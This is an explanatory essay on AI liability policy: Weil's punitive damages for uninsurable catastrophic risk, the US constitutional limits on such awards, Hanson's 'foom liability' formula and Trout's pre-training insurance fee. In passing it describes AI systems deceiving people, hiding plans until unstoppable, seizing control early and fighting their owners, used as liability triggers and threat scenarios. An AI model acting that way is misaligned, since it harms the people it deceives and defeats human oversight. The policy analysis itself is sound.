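Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier makes up for real victims who never collect, whereas Weil's award is for a catastrophe that has not happened and so has no victims. He could not simply use their formula because it divides by the probability that a court will make the developer pay, which is zero for human extinction. He therefore charges the developer for the catastrophe when a different event occurs.

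Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on a risk that never materialised. Courts also require malice or recklessness, which a claimant could seldom prove against a developer that thought its model was safe. Weil would drop this requirement because a careful developer can also impose a risk it will never pay for. In episode 28 of the podcast AXRP (2024), he said that courts had not adopted even Polinsky and Shavell's more modest reform, and that people should not expect them to adopt his. He speculated that many judges see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval and are therefore reluctant to punish someone who was merely careless. He puts more hope in legislation, though he added that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue.

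### What the Constitution allows

A statute could remove the malice requirement, but it would still have to satisfy the US Constitution, which forbids states to take property without due process of law. The US Supreme Court has used that prohibition to limit punitive damages.

*TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) is the most helpful decision for Weil. TXO, an oil company, made a baseless claim about the ownership of some drilling rights to reduce the royalties it owed Alliance. The jury awarded Alliance the $19,000 it had spent defending itself, plus $10 million in punitive damages, 526 times as much. The Supreme Court upheld the award, partly because the scheme could have cost Alliance millions if it had succeeded. The leading opinion quoted an example in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, but a jury could still make him pay thousands of dollars in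 punitive damages.

That example is close to the clinical trial, with the damage to the glasses corresponding to the participants' illness. But TXO acted in bad faith, and the gunman was at least reckless. The opinion also refers to the harm "likely to result" from the conduct, and a catastrophe with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening is not likely.

*State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) is a much greater obstacle. A Utah couple sued State Farm, their insurer, for refusing to settle a claim over a fatal crash. Utah's highest court allowed them $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court overturned the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. It allowed for exceptions, such as an especially outrageous act that causes only a small financial loss. The Utah court had partly justified the award on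 the grounds that State Farm would be punished in at most one out of every 50,000 cases, which is a form of Polinsky and Shavell's argument. The Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered. Law Journal Newsletters' *An Economist Defends Against Punitive Damages* (2008) advises companies that a rigorous analysis of the claimant's actual harm may be their best defence.

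If a court set punitive damages at nine times the compensation, the developer in the example would owe $90 million in punitive damages. The developer would expect to pay $900,000 for a risk of $100 million, which would hardly affect its decision.

In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), an Oregon smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, though it may consider the danger to them when deciding how blameworthy the conduct was. The majority added that the potential harm a court considers is potential harm to *the claimant*. Nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on other people.

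Claimants could try to work within these limits. Suppose the accident injures 100 people, all of whom the catastrophe would have killed. Weil says American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which puts the claimants' own potential loss at $1 billion. Nine times that is $9 billion, close to the award the example needs. The argument works only if the judges ignore how unlikely the catastrophe was. If they multiply the $1 billion by 1 in 100,000, the potential loss is $10,000. The justices in *TXO* did not have to decide whether to discount for probability in this way, because the harm there was a likely result of the scheme.

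Weil thinks a statute might meet some of these concerns by warning developers in advance what they could owe. The warning would address the complaint about fair notice, but it is harder to see how it would answer the majority in *Williams*, who objected to punishing a defendant for injuries to people who were not parties to the lawsuit.

### When the estimate is wrong

Even if the Constitution allowed the award, a jury would have to estimate the very small probability of the catastrophe. The table shows what happens in the example if that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, assuming for now that the developer can pay whatever the court orders.

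| Jury's estimate of the catastrophe | Punitive award | Developer's expected punitive bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (ten times too high) | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 (correct) | $10 billion | $100 million |
| 1 in 1 million (ten times too low) | $1 billion | $10 million |

A developer that expects the low estimate will not spend $30 million to remove the danger. If no such precaution existed, a developer that expected the high estimate would cancel a release worth $400 million, even though its expected harm is only about $100 million. An error about the accident's probability matters just as much. If the jury thinks the accident had a 1 per cent chance when the true figure was 0.1 per cent, the developer expects to pay a tenth of what it should.

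Weil suggests building the estimate from tests of the model. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, and another would estimate the chance that a capable model would do it. If those chances were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, that route's probability would be 1 in 100,000. Adding up the probabilities for all the tested routes gives a minimum, because the testers may have missed some routes. The jury would have to base the probability on what the developer knew or should have known before the release, so testers could use the accident to decide where to look but not to raise the probability. Jurors who have just heard about a model deceiving sick people may find it difficult to keep that from affecting their estimate.

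Lawmakers would also need to consider how the law values a catastrophe. In almost every state, wrongful death law awards no damages for the value of a person's life to that person. Weil points out that, taken literally, this rule would make the damages for a quick and painless human extinction zero, since there would be no hospital bills and no surviving relatives. He doubts that judges would apply the rule so literally, but he would still change the statutes.

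He has several replies to the charge that juries can't do all this:

- They only need to be right on average, because a developer responds to the award it expects.
- They would know more than a regulator writing rules in advance, since they would have seen how the system failed.
- Anyone who wants to reduce the risk has to estimate its size, at least implicitly, to know which precautions are worth their cost.

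The point about averages depends on how rich the developer is. Suppose it owns $12 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $1 billion or $19 billion. The average award is the correct $10 billion, but the developer can't pay more than $12 billion, so it expects to pay $6.5 billion. A rough estimate is often enough for regulators to require a precaution, whereas every error by a jury changes what the developer expects to pay.

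### Precautions that must overlap

Weil's scheme works only if a developer's precautions against small accidents also make the catastrophe less likely. He measures this overlap with an "elasticity". If precautions that would halve the claimant's expected harm would also halve the risk of a catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they would reduce that risk by only 10 per cent, it is 0.2. In the formula, EP is the elasticity for the claimant's injury, and EA is the average elasticity for all the compensable harm the system might do.

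Suppose the model could cause two kinds of $10 million accident, each with a 1 per cent chance. It might deceive people, as in the clinical trial, or make a simple arithmetic error in a drug dose. Precautions against deception have an elasticity of 0.9, because a model that deceives people could also hide a much larger plan. Precautions against arithmetic errors have an elasticity of 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the formula gives $9 billion for an accident caused by deception and $1 billion for one caused by an arithmetic error. The developer's expected bill is still $100 million, but it now has far more reason to prevent deception.

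Comparing each injury with the average can make the award too large. If arithmetic errors were the only accidents the model could cause, their elasticity would be the average, so the fraction would be 1 and the award would be the full $10 billion, even though preventing those errors would do almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe.

Weil accepts that developers could prevent the small accidents "without doing very much to mitigate the catastrophic risk", and says the formula must therefore give heavy weight to the overlap. The formula also provides some protection through CT. If the developer reduces the chance of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent and does nothing else, the award for an accident should rise from $10 billion to $100 billion. Expected punitive damages would stay at $100 million, so the developer would gain almost nothing. But this works only if the jury notices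 the lower chance and the developer can pay $100 billion.

### If no small accident comes first

If an accident is rare, the award must be enormous to cover the risk, and it may bankrupt the developer before it has paid the full amount. The developer in the example can pay at most the $5 billion it owns, so its expected bill falls quickly as the accident becomes less likely.

| Chance of the $10 million accident | Punitive award needed | What the developer expects to pay |
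|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | About $100 million |
| 1% | $10 billion | $50 million |
| 0.1% | $100 billion | $5 million |
| None | No accident, so no award | $0 |

The most a developer can generally expect to pay is its assets multiplied by the chance of an accident. Reducing that chance from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent would save the developer about $95 million, even if the catastrophe remained just as likely and every jury applied the formula perfectly.

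Weil replies that punitive damages can work without a long series of accidents, as long as a particular system will probably cause a small one before a catastrophe and the developer expects this when it decides what to do. He thinks such accidents are plausible, because a dangerous system might have narrow goals, fail to hide what it was doing, or try to take control too early. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives him some support, since it shows that a system can do limited damage while revealing a larger danger, but it does not show that the most capable systems will give the same warning. One of the field's biggest worries is a system that can conceal its plans until nobody can stop it, and such a system is also the least likely to cause an early accident. Weil concedes that catastrophes without warning would require other policies.

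Weil would address the risk of bankruptcy by making insurance compulsory. An insurer that covered the $10 billion award would charge about $100 million before the release, provided it expected juries to estimate the risk correctly. The developer would then pay for the danger whether or not an accident followed. Like Trout, Weil expects insurers to restrain overconfident developers. But insurers don't sell anywhere near $10 billion of this cover, and states including California and New York generally forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a statute requiring it would also have to override those bans.

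### Foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed making developers pay more for accidents that resemble the start of a catastrophe. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that it escapes human control. Hanson thinks this less likely than many people in the field do. In Hanson's *Foom Liability* he looks for a rule that would be cheap if the danger is small and valuable if it is large. Developers would be strictly liable, would have to insure, and would owe

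D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims, and the legislature would choose M, which is more than zero, and F, which is more than one. N is the number of conditions, out of eight, that contributed to the harm:

1. the system was improving itself
2. it acted as an agent
3. it could do a wide range of tasks
4. it deceived people intentionally
5. its owner monitored it negligently
6. its values changed greatly
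7. it fought its owner for control of itself
8. it stole property from someone other than its owner.

Under the formula, the jury does not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose M is $1 million and F is 10. If a model causes a $10 million accident and meets three conditions, the damages are $11 million × 1,000, or $11 billion. If the jury finds only two, they are $1.1 billion, and if it finds four, $110 billion. A disagreement over whether a model can do a "wide" range of tasks would change the damages tenfold, the same error as in the earlier table. A smaller F reduces the effect of each disagreement, but it also reduces the largest awards.

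Comparing the two schemes on AXRP, Weil objected that many of the conditions in Hanson's formula are matters of degree and that the formula weights them equally. He prefers to base damages on the risk itself, even though it is hard to estimate, but he would welcome a simpler formula that came close to his. Under Hanson's rule, developers can at least know beforehand which behaviour would increase the damages they owe.

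A reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Its author at first thought foom liability would amount to a near-total ban on advanced AI, but came to see it as a modest improvement on a pause or ban.

### A charge paid before training

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Cristian Trout (2024) doubts that the punitive damages Weil proposes would make developers more careful, because a court's estimate would be an indirect and unreliable signal of what to fix. A developer might think it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on safety research. Trout wants developers to jointly own a specialist insurer, and would leave the risks that no insurer can cover to the state.

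Under his scheme, any developer training a model above a set size would have to pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the risk of a disaster. In return, the government would take over the developer's liability for such disasters. In the invented example, the fee would be $100 million, which the developer can afford and would have to pay even if no small accident ever happened. The government would not need to know the chance of a small accident or how far the precautions overlapped, but it would still need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

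For that, it would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the group expected 10 per cent of its members to choose 1 in 10,000 and 25 per cent did, those who chose it would earn a bonus. An expert who believes that most of the others will be honest does best by being honest too.

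A developer still has a reason to understate the danger. Trout would make sure that most of the experts were independent, and might leave out a developer's own answers when setting its fee. These precautions are sensible, but the method rewards answers that prove more common than the experts predicted. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check those answers against, so the fee will be wrong if the whole field misunderstands the danger.

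The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many supporters. In the usual version of this method, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million to a project, it would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government, whereas a project with a single $4 million contribution would receive nothing from the government.

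Weil is sceptical of taxing AI risk. A government can tax every tonne of carbon dioxide at the same rate because each does the same damage, but two AI models of the same size may differ greatly in how dangerous they are. He would prefer to decide what a developer owes after something has gone wrong, when more is known. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that the US government charged nuclear plants for the cover it provided. The fees depended on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could reduce them only by building a smaller plant. Yet Trout recommends basing the AI fee on the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the software. Unless the fee also reflected precautions, a developer that had spent $30 million on removing the danger would owe the same $100 million as one that had done nothing.
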